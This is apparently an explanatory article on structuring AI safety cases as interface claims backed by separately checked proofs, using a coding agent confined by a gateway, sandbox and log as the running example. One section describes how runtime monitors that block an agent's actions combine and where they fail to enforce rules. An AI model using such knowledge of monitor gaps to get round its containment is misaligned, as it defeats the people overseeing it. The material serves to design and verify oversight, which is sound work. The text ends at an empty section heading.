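# Splitting AI safety cases into interface claims and separately checked proofs

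## Safety cases, interface claims and supporting proofs

A safety case is a structured argument, resting on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aerospace, car making and healthcare followed, and AI developers have recently begun to work with them too. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which covers arguments about security or reliability as well as safety.

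A safety case for an AI system can have two layers. The upper layer consists of interface claims, which are short statements of what each component guarantees to the rest of the system and under what assumptions. They don't describe how the component meets its guarantees. The lower layer contains the support for each claim, which can be a supporting proof (a formal proof that a computer has checked), a test or an experiment. A reviewer can then follow the whole argument from the interface claims, while specialists check each piece of support separately.

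### The parts of a safety case

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into three elements. The claim is a statement of the property at issue. The evidence is what people have observed or established about the system's design, construction and behaviour. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and it usually relies on sub-claims that each need their own support.

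A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs software for a programmer. In this example, it may write only inside one project folder and send data only to approved addresses. The system has four components. The model reads the task and produces requests, such as saving text to a file. A tool gateway, which is ordinary software, receives each request and either forwards it for execution or refuses it. A sandbox encloses the model and every program it starts, and blocks any other route to the disk or the network. A log records the requests and the gateway's decisions.

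Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing such an argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. Claims are "goals", in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals below it, and a "solution", in a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Ovals hold assumptions, which the author leaves unsupported on purpose and which apply to everything beneath the point where they attach. In outline, the coding agent's case might look like this:

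```
Goal 1: The agent changes files only inside the project folder
        and sends data only to approved addresses.
|
|-- Assumption: The machine runs the versions of the gateway and
|               the sandbox that the engineers examined.
|
`-- Strategy: Argument over the two components that control access
    |
    |-- Goal 2: The gateway forwards a request only if it names a
    |   |       file in the folder or an approved address.
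    |   `-- Solution: Machine-checked proof about the gateway
    |
    `-- Goal 3: Files change and data leave only through requests
        |       that the gateway has forwarded.
        `-- Solution: Test report on the sandbox
```

The diagram here is a tree, but the standard allows one item of evidence to support several goals, as long as no goal ends up supporting itself. The standard also states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

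The outline includes neither the model nor the log. Goal 1 has to hold whatever the model requests, so the case needs no claim about the model's intentions or skill. But Goal 1 is very narrow. It does not cover whether the code that the agent writes inside the folder is any good, or even harmless. The log lets people find out afterwards what happened and would support a separate claim about that, but it does not confine anything to the folder.

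### Why long cases are hard to check

Real cases are far larger than this outline, partly because, as Feakins and colleagues note, they can contain both system-level and component-level analyses. Someone reviewing the claim about approved addresses must ask whether the gateway and the sandbox together leave any route uncovered, which is a question about the whole system. If the document is undivided, the reviewer has to assess how the gateway treats individual requests and then use that assessment to answer the system question. A reviewer reading at one level can easily assume that the other level deals with a gap.

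Reviewers told the Safety-Critical Systems Club that their main difficulty was working out what the argument was, and the standard describes them as doing "industrial archaeology" to find it. Rushby doubts that human reasoning can reliably assess arguments of the usual size. He also worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion one already holds.

The loss of Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, shows how badly a safety case can fail. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 service personnel aboard died. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, discussed it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The aircraft's original manufacturers had spent four years on its safety case, yet 40% of the risks remained open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one.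 He found that military safety cases in general buried major hazards in impenetrable detail, and he had seen GSN drawings that were yards long.

A short upper layer would have made the open risks hard to overlook, but it would not have helped with a hazard that nobody had listed. Haddon-Cave also blames more than length. For example, the people who operated the aircraft had no part in writing the case. Still, he cites with approval an earlier remedy close to the two-layer idea. After his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen thought it sufficient for a safety case to point to the methods used and to where a reader can find the details.

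Some operators have since shortened their safety cases. According to DNV's *The problem with safety cases*, the consultancy cut the cases for several North Sea installations from about 1,000 pages to about 300. This is DNV's account of its own work, and the reduction in length does not show that reviewers catch more errors in the shorter versions.

### Statements and proofs

Mathematicians keep long arguments manageable by separating a theorem's statement from its proof. For example, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. Someone who uses this theorem can rely on the statement without working through the proof again. If a shorter proof is found, nothing that depends on the theorem has to change. But users need the exact statement, because the theorem is false without the clause about order.

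An interface claim corresponds to the statement of a theorem. If engineers rewrite the gateway to make it faster, they must prove the new code correct, but the argument that combines the claim about the gateway with the sandbox stays the same as long as the claim's wording does. The comparison is limited because a theorem about primes is only about abstract objects, while a claim about a gateway is about a program on a particular machine.

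Proofs about software tend to be long and dull, and people make mistakes when checking them by hand. A proof assistant is software in which an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, which the software then checks. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. Much of a proof assistant consists of tools that search for proofs or fill in routine steps. A much smaller program, the proof checker or kernel, accepts a finished proof only if every step follows the rules of the underlying logic. A faulty search tool may waste the author's time, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. Whether the kernel accepts a proof therefore doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

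The formal statement that a proof is about is the specification. For the gateway, let P be the set of files in the project folder and A the set of approved addresses. A specification might then read:

- For every request r that the gateway forwards, if r is a request to write, the file that r names belongs to P.
- For every request r that the gateway forwards, if r is a request to send data, the address that r names belongs to A.

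A proof of these two lines covers all possible requests, which no finite set of tests can do, but it establishes only what the two lines specify. A gateway that refused every request would satisfy the specification and still be useless to the programmer.

The trusted base is everything outside a checked proof that must be correct for the proof to establish the intended property. It includes the kernel, any axioms that the author added, the specification, and the hardware that runs the checker. If engineers prove a property of the gateway's source code and want to rely on it for the running program, the trusted base also includes the compiler, unless they verify the compiler's translation as well. The proof itself is not part of the trusted base, however long it is, because the kernel checks it.

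### Four questions

Once claims and proofs are apart, so are four questions that a single long document runs together.

For the coding agent, one can check whether the interface claims together imply the top claim, Goal 1, by trying to derive it directly, without reading the gateway's code. Suppose that some file f changes during a session. The sandbox claim implies that the change came through a request r that the gateway forwarded, and the gateway claim implies that r names a file in P. To conclude that f belongs to P, the derivation needs one more premise, that carrying out a request changes no file except the one it names. Without it, f might not be the file that r names. A human reader may well supply this premise without noticing, but a proof assistant would reject the derivation until someone wrote it down. Someone would then have to support the premise, perhaps as a claim about the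 operating system.

Checking whether a component satisfies its claim involves examining its code without considering the rest of the system. For the gateway, this might produce a proof. A sandbox often relies on a large operating system that no one on the project has the means to verify, so the support for its claim may come from tests instead. The upper layer has the same form in both cases, but the strength of the support differs, so a reader needs to know whether a claim is backed by a proof or by tests.

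A valid proof may not establish the claim as worded, because the kernel checks the proof against a specification, not against the English sentence that the reviewer reads. For example, Goal 1 is about changing files, but the specification above mentions only requests to write. A gateway could meet that specification and still forward a request to delete something outside the folder, which would make the claim false even though the proof is correct. Someone therefore has to compare the specification with the English claim.

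Environment assumptions are statements about the world outside the formal model that a proof relies on without proving. In the coding agent's case, the machine must be running the gateway that the engineers examined, and the approved list must contain the addresses that the programmer meant. A proof can't reveal that an administrator mistyped an address, so someone has to check the actual system, and check it again after changes.

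A machine can do most of the work of checking that a component's code matches its specification. It can also do most of the work of checking the implication between claims, once people have written the claims in a formal language. People have to check the other two matters themselves. An announcement that a system is "formally verified" usually refers only to the match between code and specification, so the other three matters are worth asking about.

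### Formal proof among other kinds of evidence

For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found, and built reusable templates from the categories. Their work helps show how small a part of a whole safety case formal proof may be.

They distinguish claims that assert safety outright or by comparison with another system, claims that hold only within stated operating conditions, and claims that rest on a limit to what the system can do. The coding agent's Goal 1 is of the third kind. It combines what they call an access-limited claim (the system cannot reach unauthorised networks or data) with a tool-use-limited one (the system can invoke only approved tools). Both are control-based, meaning that something outside the model enforces the limit. If the programmer had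 relied instead on the model's trained tendency to refuse improper requests, the claim would be intrinsic, and supporting it would require studying the model.

Their arguments range from showing that several layers of protection jointly suffice, through comparison with a baseline and estimates of risk, to conformity with a recognised standard. Evidence falls into seven families, and a full case for the coding agent could draw on all of them:

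| Evidence family | What it might be for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Results from testers who try to make the agent write outside the folder |
| Comparative benchmarking | Rates of improper requests from the new model and its predecessor |
| Model-based risk analysis | An estimate of how often errors in the approved list would expose data |
| Expert-derived | Security engineers' structured judgement of plausible failures |
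| Formal verification | A machine-checked proof that the gateway meets its specification |
| Operational and field data | Log records from sessions with real users |
| Mechanistic | Analysis of the internal processes that lead the model to request an address |

Lee and colleagues found that AI safety cases most often pair a conditional claim with empirical evidence. For formal verification, they list quality conditions: sound proofs, qualified tools, a close match between the verified model and the system as built, traceable assumptions, and coverage of the critical properties. These conditions concern the component, the specification and the environment. The argument has to show that the sub-claims together establish the top claim, and the framework is less rigorous on this point than it appears. Its worked example of deductive reasoning is a document-evaluation system with four layers: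 policy, testing, control and monitoring. Each layer meets its acceptance criteria, one of which is a success rate above 95% in fairness and robustness tests, and the conclusion is that the system is acceptable and safe. That follows only if meeting those criteria is enough for safety. The argument depends mainly on this premise, but the example doesn't include it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also expects AI safety cases to combine empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments. In its 2024 outline, AISI wrote that researchers disagree widely about how practical formal proof is, and that it was unclear whether such methods could scale to the most capable models. The coding agent's safety case avoids that doubt because its proof covers a gateway, not the model.

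### Several traditions, no single standard

No single established standard prescribes the two-layer approach, which combines parts from different fields. The explicit argument and its notation come from safety engineering. Proof assistants and specifications come from mathematical logic and program verification. The contract, an interface claim that pairs assumptions with a guarantee, comes from software engineering. Many claims still depend on behavioural tests, which come from research on AI models.

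The closest earlier proposal is Rushby's. He first rearranges an argument so that each step rests on either sub-claims or evidence, but not both. Reviewers weigh the evidence for a claim and decide whether it meets the threshold for treating the claim as settled. When a step rests on sub-claims, those sub-claims must deductively entail its conclusion. All the uncertainty is then in the claims at the bottom of the argument, which rest on evidence, and the steps above them can be checked like a proof. The two-layer approach keeps this division and allows some of the bottom claims to have proofs too.

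Rushby also saw a danger in dividing the work. The people who define a sub-claim and the people who use it must understand it the same way, and he thought existing notations were too vague to ensure this. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard has since developed its notation for modular arguments, including interfaces and contracts between modules. A shared notation helps, but two teams can still interpret the same English sentence differently.

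Feakins and colleagues object to division for a different reason. They criticize a proposal to write separate safety cases for stages of an AI model's development, such as pretraining. They argue that this loses the view of the system as a whole, which they regard as a strength of the safety case. The same worry applies to dividing a safety case by component. Checking that the interface claims imply the top claim restores a view of the whole, but only for the hazards that the top claim mentions. If nobody thought to include harmful code written inside the project folder, even a perfect derivation of Goal 1 will not reveal that hazard.

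It is unclear how much the split helps in practice, and there is little evidence on safety cases in general. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* found very little research evaluating whether the methods work as a whole, despite a large literature on how to structure, review and formalise them. Rushby called his own demand for strictly deductive steps radical and left open whether engineers could meet it.

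## Stating what each component promises and combining the promises

Aircraft makers had a practical reason to divide their safety cases when they began to adopt integrated modular avionics, in which functions that used to have their own computers run on shared ones. Engineers can then add or move functions during an aircraft's life, but a conventional safety case covers one fixed configuration. Engineers would lose that flexibility if they wrote a case for only one configuration, and covering every possible configuration would cost too much. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the safety case into modules that engineers can combine, remove and replace.

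### Public claims and borrowed claims

Each of Kelly's modules has its own goals, argument and evidence, and a declared interface with seven parts. For the coding agent's gateway, the interface might look like this:

| Part of the interface | Possible entry for the gateway's module |
|---|---|
| Goals that the module supports | The gateway forwards a request only if it names a file in the folder or an approved address |
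| Evidence that it presents | The machine-checked proof |
| Context that it defines | What counts as a request, a session and an approved address |
| Goals that still need support from some other module | Nobody alters the gateway's program or settings during a session |
| Goals borrowed from a named module | The operating system starts the gateway before the agent |
| Evidence borrowed from a named module | The test report on the start-up sequence |
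| Context borrowed from a named module | The list of machines in use |

The module's author chooses which goals to make public. For example, the gateway proof may need an intermediate claim about how the gateway reads abbreviated file names. If that claim stays internal, engineers can later reorganise the proof without consulting anyone. But Kelly does not let authors hide context or evidence, however deep in the module it appears, because two modules can each be sound and still rest on contradictory assumptions. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the harm undeclared assumptions can do when engineers reuse a component.

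To rely on a claim from another module, an author draws an "away goal", a copy of the claim labelled with the name of the module that supports it. In the current GSN standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group requires the copy to repeat the original wording exactly.

To combine two modules, engineers match the goals that need support in each module with goals that the other supports. They also confirm that the modules' context and evidence are consistent, and that every borrowed item exists at the location given in its label. They record the result in a table, which Kelly calls a contract. "Module agreement" is a clearer name, because the table describes a match between modules rather than one component's assumptions and guarantee. If a replacement module upholds the agreement, the rest of the argument remains valid without another review.

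The tables worked badly in practice. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a trial on an aircraft system that the UK Ministry of Defence funded and a group of aerospace companies carried out. A row of the table could pair a goal that needed support with a goal that provided it, but had no place to explain why the second goal was enough to support the first. The group replaced the table with a small GSN module that contains both goals and the argument connecting them. The GSN standard now has a symbol for such modules.

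One example shows the kind of mismatch this argument must rule out. The module about the aircraft's applications relies on the claim that the computing platform prevents unwanted communication between them. The platform's module contains a claim about partitioning, which keeps programs apart, and the two claims seem to match. But a note further down in that module limits its argument to two partitions, p and q. The match therefore fails for an application in any other partition, and someone who compared only the headline claims would not notice.

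Fenn and colleagues also found Kelly's consistency check extremely hard to apply. The platform's context might refer to modes of the operating system that the application's authors have never heard of, so the two contexts will almost never match directly. They settled for asking whether the supporting claim is enough within the context of the claim that needs it, and whether all the context can be true at once. They left open how to argue this. Software support is also incomplete in at least one case, since the GSN tool gsn2x handles neither module interfaces nor agreements between modules, according to its *Standard support* page.

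Another risk of dividing a case, which Kelly describes in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, is that each team may assume another team is handling a safety objective, so that nobody does. He therefore wants some modules to cover interactions between components. He also sees a use for partial cases. The vendor of an operating system can't write a complete safety case, because it doesn't know what system the product will end up in, but it can supply the claims that buyers usually need, such as separation between programs' memory, along with their evidence and context. The supplier of a sandbox could do the same.

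### Contracts as pairs

Some of the difficulty with context comes from writing it in English. If engineers write a claim formally, as a contract (A, G) with assumption A and guarantee G, a machine can check whether one component's guarantee covers another's assumption. The assumption and guarantee are both conditions on a complete history of the system, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. (This A is unrelated to the A in the gateway's specification, which is the set of approved addresses.)

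A component satisfies the contract if, in every history that the component allows, either the assumption A is false or the guarantee G is true. The contract requires nothing of the component when its surroundings break the assumption. Every component therefore satisfies a contract whose assumption can never be true, so a reviewer should ask whether the system can meet each assumption. Tests often support only the weaker statement that the guarantee holds with some probability, and combining such statements requires different rules.

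Two contracts can be written differently but be satisfied by the same components. For example, a component satisfies (A, G) exactly when it satisfies the contract with assumption A and guarantee "not A, or G". The theory uses this longer guarantee, called the saturated form, so that contracts can be compared directly. In the definitions that follow, G1 and G2 are in saturated form.

Contract C1 refines contract C2 if A2 implies A1 and G1 implies G2, meaning that C1 assumes no more than C2 and guarantees at least as much. Any component that satisfies C1 can replace one that satisfies C2. Suppose engineers change the gateway so that it forwards only requests about text files, without assuming anything new about its surroundings. The new contract refines the old one, so the higher-level argument does not change. A faster gateway that works only when requests arrive one at a time has an extra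 assumption, so its contract does not refine the old one. Before using this gateway, engineers have to show that the rest of the system delivers requests one at a time.

When two components work together, their contracts combine as follows:

```
Joint guarantee:   G1 and G2
Joint assumption:  (A1 and A2), or not (G1 and G2)
```

The second half of the joint assumption lets one component's guarantee discharge part of the other's assumption. If both components satisfy their contracts, G1 and G2 are true in every history that can occur. The joint assumption therefore requires A1 and A2 to be true only in histories where G1 and G2 are both true.

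The log guarantees a record of every forwarded request, assuming that the machine stays on and that the gateway reports each request before forwarding it. The gateway guarantees that it makes these reports, assuming only that the machine stays on. Under the formula, the combined contract assumes only that the machine stays on, because the gateway's guarantee covers the log's assumption about reports.

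Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin proved these rules in the proof assistant Coq in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*. They showed that if each component satisfies its own contract and the surroundings meet the joint assumption, then the pair satisfies the joint contract and each component's assumption is met. They also proved that the joint contract refines every other contract with this property, so no stronger general result follows from the same two contracts.

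The theory they formalised comes from *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018). Engineers had developed many kinds of contract separately, and Benveniste and colleagues derived their common rules from one very abstract definition. In the related interface theories of Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger, two components are compatible if they can work together without error in at least one environment.

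Engineers can also work backwards from the top claim. For example, a team with a finished gateway may want to know what to require of the sandbox it is about to buy. Companies usually decide this by rules of thumb. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* defines an operation that yields the least demanding contract for the missing component that still supports the top claim, which leaves the supplier as much freedom as possible.

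### Contracts for the coding agent

In the following contracts, "the agent" means the model and every program it starts. Changes that an administrator makes, or that the log makes to its own file, don't count as the agent's.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Nobody alters the gateway's program or settings | Every request that the gateway forwards names a file in the project folder or an approved address, and the gateway reports it to the log first |
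| Sandbox | Carrying out a forwarded request affects only the file or address that it names | Whenever the agent changes a file or sends data, the gateway has already forwarded a request that names that file or address |
| Log | The gateway reports each request before forwarding it, and nobody else alters the log's records | The log contains a record of every forwarded request |

The top claim, Goal 1, is that the agent changes files only inside the project folder and sends data only to approved addresses. Deriving it requires the contracts for the gateway and the sandbox, plus two statements about their surroundings. The first is that the gateway's program and settings files are outside the project folder. The second is that nobody except possibly the agent alters these files during the session.

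Suppose that the agent does change a file outside the folder, and let f be the first such file.

1. By the sandbox's guarantee, the gateway had already forwarded a request that names f.
2. Up to that moment, the agent had changed only files inside the folder, because f was the first one outside it.
3. The gateway's program and settings lie outside the folder, so the agent had not altered them. Nobody else had altered them either.
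4. The gateway's assumption was therefore true when it forwarded the request, so its guarantee applied and f lies inside the folder. This contradicts the choice of f.

The agent therefore never changes a file outside the folder, so the gateway's settings stay intact for the whole session and every forwarded request to send data names an approved address. The sandbox's guarantee then implies that the agent sends data only to approved addresses.

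The gateway assumed that nobody alters its program or settings. The derivation has discharged this assumption for the agent but not for anyone else. The combined system therefore has three assumptions left, all environment assumptions: the location of the gateway's files, the absence of changes by others, and the sandbox's assumption that carrying out a request affects only what the request names.

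Without the statement that the gateway's files lie outside the project folder, the derivation still shows that the agent had changed only files inside the folder. It no longer shows that the gateway's settings are intact, because the settings file might be one of those files. The gateway's assumption may then be false, in which case the gateway's guarantee doesn't apply to f. Every component still satisfies its contract, so neither the gateway's proof nor the sandbox's tests would reveal the problem. It appears only when someone tries to combine the two contracts and can't complete the step about the settings.

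Goal 1 does not depend on the log, but the log supports the separate claim that investigators can trace every file change by the agent to a record. If the agent changes a file, the gateway has forwarded a request that names that file. The gateway reported the request before forwarding it, so the log contains a record of it. This argument assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the log's records, which Goal 1 ensures if the log's file is outside the project folder. Goal 1, itself a derived claim, then serves as a premise for the claim about tracing. A stricter gateway contract could also require each request to include a proof that it is permitted.

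### When each component relies on the other

The argument for Goal 1 looks circular. The gateway works correctly as long as its settings are intact, and the settings stay intact as long as the gateway works correctly. Arguments of this kind are only sometimes valid.

When two components rely on each other's guarantees, the combination rule alone does not prove either guarantee. Suppose component 1 guarantees X assuming Y, and component 2 guarantees Y assuming X. The joint guarantee is that X and Y are either both true or both false, and the joint assumption is that at least one of them is true. Something else therefore has to establish X or Y first.

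For some properties, the order of events in time can supply it. A safety property, in the technical sense, states that something bad, such as a change to a file outside the folder, never happens. If a system violates such a property, it does so at a definite moment, so there is a first violation. Suppose both guarantees hold at the start, and each component keeps its own guarantee at the next moment if the other's has held until now. Then neither component can be the first to fail. This argument is induction over time, and the derivation of Goal 1 used it by choosing f as the first file outside the folder.

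The delay between one moment and the next is essential. If each component can react to the other at the same instant, both guarantees can fail without either failing first. In the coding agent, the order is clear because the gateway decides on a request before anyone carries it out.

The argument can break down for liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Suppose the programmer also wants permitted requests to go through eventually. The gateway's contract might be that it eventually forwards a request if the log eventually confirms the record, and the log's contract that it eventually confirms the record if the gateway eventually forwards the request. If both wait forever, each assumption is false, so both components satisfy their contracts even though no request goes through. Induction doesn't help because the good event could always still come later, so there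 is no first violation. Engineers can remove the circularity by having the log confirm each record as soon as it receives the gateway's report, whatever the gateway does next. The standstill would not violate Goal 1, which is a safety property.

Modules of a safety case can also depend on each other without making the argument circular. Kelly points out that module A may support one claim in module B while B supports an unrelated claim in A. So a reviewer who sees a loop in a module diagram has to trace the individual claims before objecting.

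### From contracts to modules

Kelly's modules resemble formal contracts, and he compared their interfaces to a method of specifying software by what a program relies on and what it guarantees. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, by McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV (2024), connects modules and contracts more closely. In their method, specialists first write contracts for the system and its components and work out which guarantees or assumptions support which others. The safety case then cites this analysis as evidence instead of reproducing it.

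The analysis determines the modules. Each component, and the system as a whole, has a module containing the argument from its assumptions to its guarantee. Each link between components has a module containing the argument that an assumption or guarantee on one side implies an assumption on the other. The example system has three components and four links, so it has eight modules. An expert on ship navigation or steel plate can then write the argument inside one module without learning contract theory.

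The example adapts work by Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), who supplied the formal proofs. Previously, a component's guarantee could directly support the whole system's guarantee, so the system's module had to contain an argument about that particular component. McGeorge and Glomsrud made one change to the theory, placing an assumption between the two guarantees. The system's module now relies only on this assumption, and a separate module shows that the component meets it. If engineers replace the component with one that has a slightly different guarantee, they revise the separate module and leave the system's module alone.

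Nešić and colleagues focused mainly on product lines, which are families of similar systems built from shared parts. Engineers can assure each part and each link once, then assemble the safety case for a particular variant. This saves the most work when a few parts can be combined in many ways. However, their argument templates refer to the theorems and definitions of contract theory, and McGeorge and Glomsrud think this would deter most practising engineers.

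The newer method is easier to use, but its example is abstract, and the expected savings are based on reasoning and industrial experience rather than a measured comparison. The theory can't establish that the contracts cover everything that matters, so McGeorge and Glomsrud leave this to subject experts. In their template, a linking module argues from an assumption or guarantee of one component to an assumption of another. The coding agent needs a more complex argument to show that the gateway's settings are protected. That argument uses induction over time to combine the sandbox's guarantee, the gateway's own earlier behaviour and the location of the files, and it would need a larger module of its own.

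### Monitors that run side by side

AI agents often run under several monitors, programs that observe an agent's actions and block those that break a rule. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers when such monitors can be combined safely. It treats each monitor as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as events occur. If no two monitors observe the same kind of event, they can't interfere with each other, and together they enforce all of their rules.

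The computation needed to verify the combination depends on how the monitors overlap. It grows only polynomially if they observe separate events or work in sequence, but exponentially in the general case. For ten monitors with eight states each, engineers have 80 states to check if they can examine the monitors one at a time, but they may have to check all 8^10 combinations of states, more than a billion, if the monitors share events. Ng and colleagues expect the general case to remain manageable because the monitors in use tend to be small. Their position paper takes the result from established work on automata and does not prove a new theorem.

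Monitors for a coding agent are likely to share events. In Ng and colleagues' coding example, one monitor restricts which tools the agent may use, another limits writing to certain directories, and a third detects when the agent reads credentials and then writes. All three must observe attempts to write, so the rule for separate events does not cover them. Engineers would have to arrange the monitors in sequence or, as Ng and colleagues suggest, use contracts that state what each monitor assumes about the others.

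Keeping the monitors' events separate would make verification easy, but it would also limit the rules they can enforce. Suppose an agent may read a password file and may send data, but must not send anything after reading the file. A monitor that observes only reading and another that observes only sending can't enforce this rule between them, because neither observes both events, which is necessary to determine their order.

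## Checking that the sub-claims imply the claim above them

Formal contracts suit components such as the gateway, but most steps in a safety case connect English sentences, and some steps rest on expert judgement. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) proposed formalising only the parts suited to it. A theorem prover, a program that finds and checks proofs, deals with those parts so that experts can spend their time on the rest, including estimates of probability, lists that may be incomplete, and appeals to experience.

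Rushby doubted that human reviewers would reliably notice if someone made a small change that turned a sound safety case into an unsound one. In his own verification work, theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments he considered obvious. He expected safety cases to be easy for a prover because their arguments are large but simple. But he saw little value in formalising them unless the checking was fully automatic.

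### Recording judgements as axioms

Rushby's example is a control system with three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. In slightly simplified notation, its top step is:

```
IF    appropriate(claim, system, context)
AND   for every h in allhazards(claim, system, context):
          handles(system, h)
THEN  safe(claim, system, context)
```

The terms "appropriate", "handles" and "allhazards" have no meaning in the prover beyond the axioms that engineers supply. One axiom states that if the document describing the hazard analysis is good, then the set of all hazards is {H1, H2, H3}. A reviewer who accepts the document adds the axiom that it is good, and the prover can then derive that the set of all hazards is {H1, H2, H3}.

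Checking this step by machine produces a useful record, even though the logic looks trivial. Rushby used PVS, a verification system from his own institute, SRI. PVS checked the example in seconds and reported which axioms the proof had used. Its report therefore lists every document that someone had to approve. These documents cover the choice of safety claim, the hazards and their severity, the formal verification that eliminated H1, the estimated probabilities of H2 and H3, and the quality of the related software. If a reviewer withdraws approval of one document, PVS can check whether the conclusion still follows.

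Rushby also considered defining the hazards by starting from all potential hazards and picking out the real ones. He rejected this because it implies that there is a fixed set of potential hazards for engineers to search, and he thought there wasn't. His "allhazards" relies on people to identify the hazards and describe their method in the attached document.

### Valid steps in ordinary language

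In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) extended the demand for valid steps to safety cases written in plain English. A step is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. They adopt Natural Language Deductivism, the standard that an informal argument should approximate a deductively valid proof. Unlike in a mathematical proof, the premises are only reasonable or plausible, so the conclusion is too.

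Their framework allows just five kinds of step, called blocks, so that authors have fewer choices to make and fewer ways to go wrong. A block usually has a side claim, an extra premise that makes the step valid. These are possible examples for the coding agent:

| Block | Possible step | Possible side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim precise | "The agent stays within its limits" becomes Goal 1 | Goal 1 covers everything that the limits were meant to cover |
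| Substitution: replace a claim with a related one | A claim about the running gateway becomes a claim about its source code | The compiler preserves the property |
| Decomposition: divide a claim into parts | A claim about all routes to the disk becomes one claim for each route | The list of routes is complete |
| Calculation: work out a value from other values | The delay per request is the sum of the gateway's delay and the log's | Nothing else delays a request |
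| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to evidence | The test report supports the claim that the sandbox blocked every attempt | The report is about the version in use |

In a decomposition, the list of parts must be complete, and the claim must distribute over the parts, meaning that it holds for the whole whenever it holds for each part. "Changes no file outside the folder" distributes over the programs that the agent starts, but "responds within one second" does not distribute over a gateway and a log that work one after the other, because each could take 0.9 seconds, for a total of 1.8.

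Bloomfield and Rushby also scrutinize the wording of claims. In one of their examples, an analyst argues that a system is reliable because it passed N tests, which almost any system will eventually do if nobody counts the failures. They change the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. A separate side claim covers the statistical theory that connects this result to reliability.

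Engineers often can't supply every premise early on. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a tool could add a side claim meaning "something missing here", which makes the step valid but has no evidence behind it. The gap then stays visible until someone fills it. In their later summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby still accept steps whose premises only make the conclusion likely, provided that the safety case's authors flag them and treat them with special care. The case's authors must also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step.

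Some advocates of safety cases prefer the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument to a deductive model. His account stresses justification over inference. Rushby replied in 2010 that Toulmin's approach suits topics such as morality, where reasonable people can disagree. A safety case concerns agreed evidence about a designed object, so he expected reasonable people to accept the conclusion of a sound argument.

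Graydon raises another objection in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. Most safety cases argue that all hazards are under control because engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with those they found. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute this conclusion even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "engineers have identified all hazards" would make the step valid, but Graydon points out that this only moves the uncertainty from the step into the premise. He is right, but Bloomfield and Rushby want the uncertainty in the premise, where someone has to state and support it.

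### The hazard step in full

The step from individual hazards to all hazards is short enough to write out in the proof assistant Lean. Here ∀ means "for every", → means "implies" and ∈ means "is a member of".

```
theorem all_mitigated {Hazard : Type}
    (Relevant Mitigated : Hazard → Prop)
    (listed : List Hazard)
    (each : ∀ h ∈ listed, Mitigated h)
    (complete : ∀ h, Relevant h → h ∈ listed) :
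    ∀ h, Relevant h → Mitigated h := by
  intro h hr
  exact each h (complete h hr)
```

The premise `each` combines the sub-claims, one per hazard, into the statement that every hazard on the list is mitigated. The premise `complete` states that every relevant hazard is on the list. The line after `complete` is the conclusion, that every relevant hazard is mitigated. The last two lines are the proof. They take any hazard h and the fact `hr` that h is relevant. Applying `complete` to `hr` shows that h is on the list, and `each` then shows that h is mitigated.

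If an author deletes the line with `complete` and shortens the last line to `exact each h hr`, Lean rejects the proof with a type error. The error message identifies the missing premise by showing that `each` needs `h ∈ listed`, whereas `hr` supplies only `Relevant h`.

A rejected proof doesn't show that a statement is false, since another proof might succeed, but here a counterexample does. Suppose the list of hazards is empty and there is one relevant hazard that nobody has mitigated. Every sub-claim is then true, because there are none, but the conclusion is false, so no proof can exist without the extra premise. The premise also matters in practice, because without it a team could make its safety case easier by listing fewer hazards.

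Lean can't check whether `complete` is true of a real system. If harmful code inside the project folder is a relevant hazard and the coding agent's list leaves it out, `complete` is false and the theorem no longer supports the conclusion about the agent.

An author can also make the premise true by defining "relevant" as "on the list". Lean will then prove `complete` immediately, but the conclusion will mean only that the team has mitigated the hazards it listed. A reviewer therefore has to read the definition of `Relevant` as well as the theorem.

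Some lists are different because engineers create the set that the list has to cover. If the gateway's program defines exactly four kinds of request, Lean can prove that a list of four covers them all. The proof will fail if someone later adds a fifth kind without extending the list. The division of labour that Rushby wanted therefore applies within the completeness premises, since a machine can prove completeness for a set that the formal model defines, but people have to search for hazards.

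### From a system model to a proof in Lean

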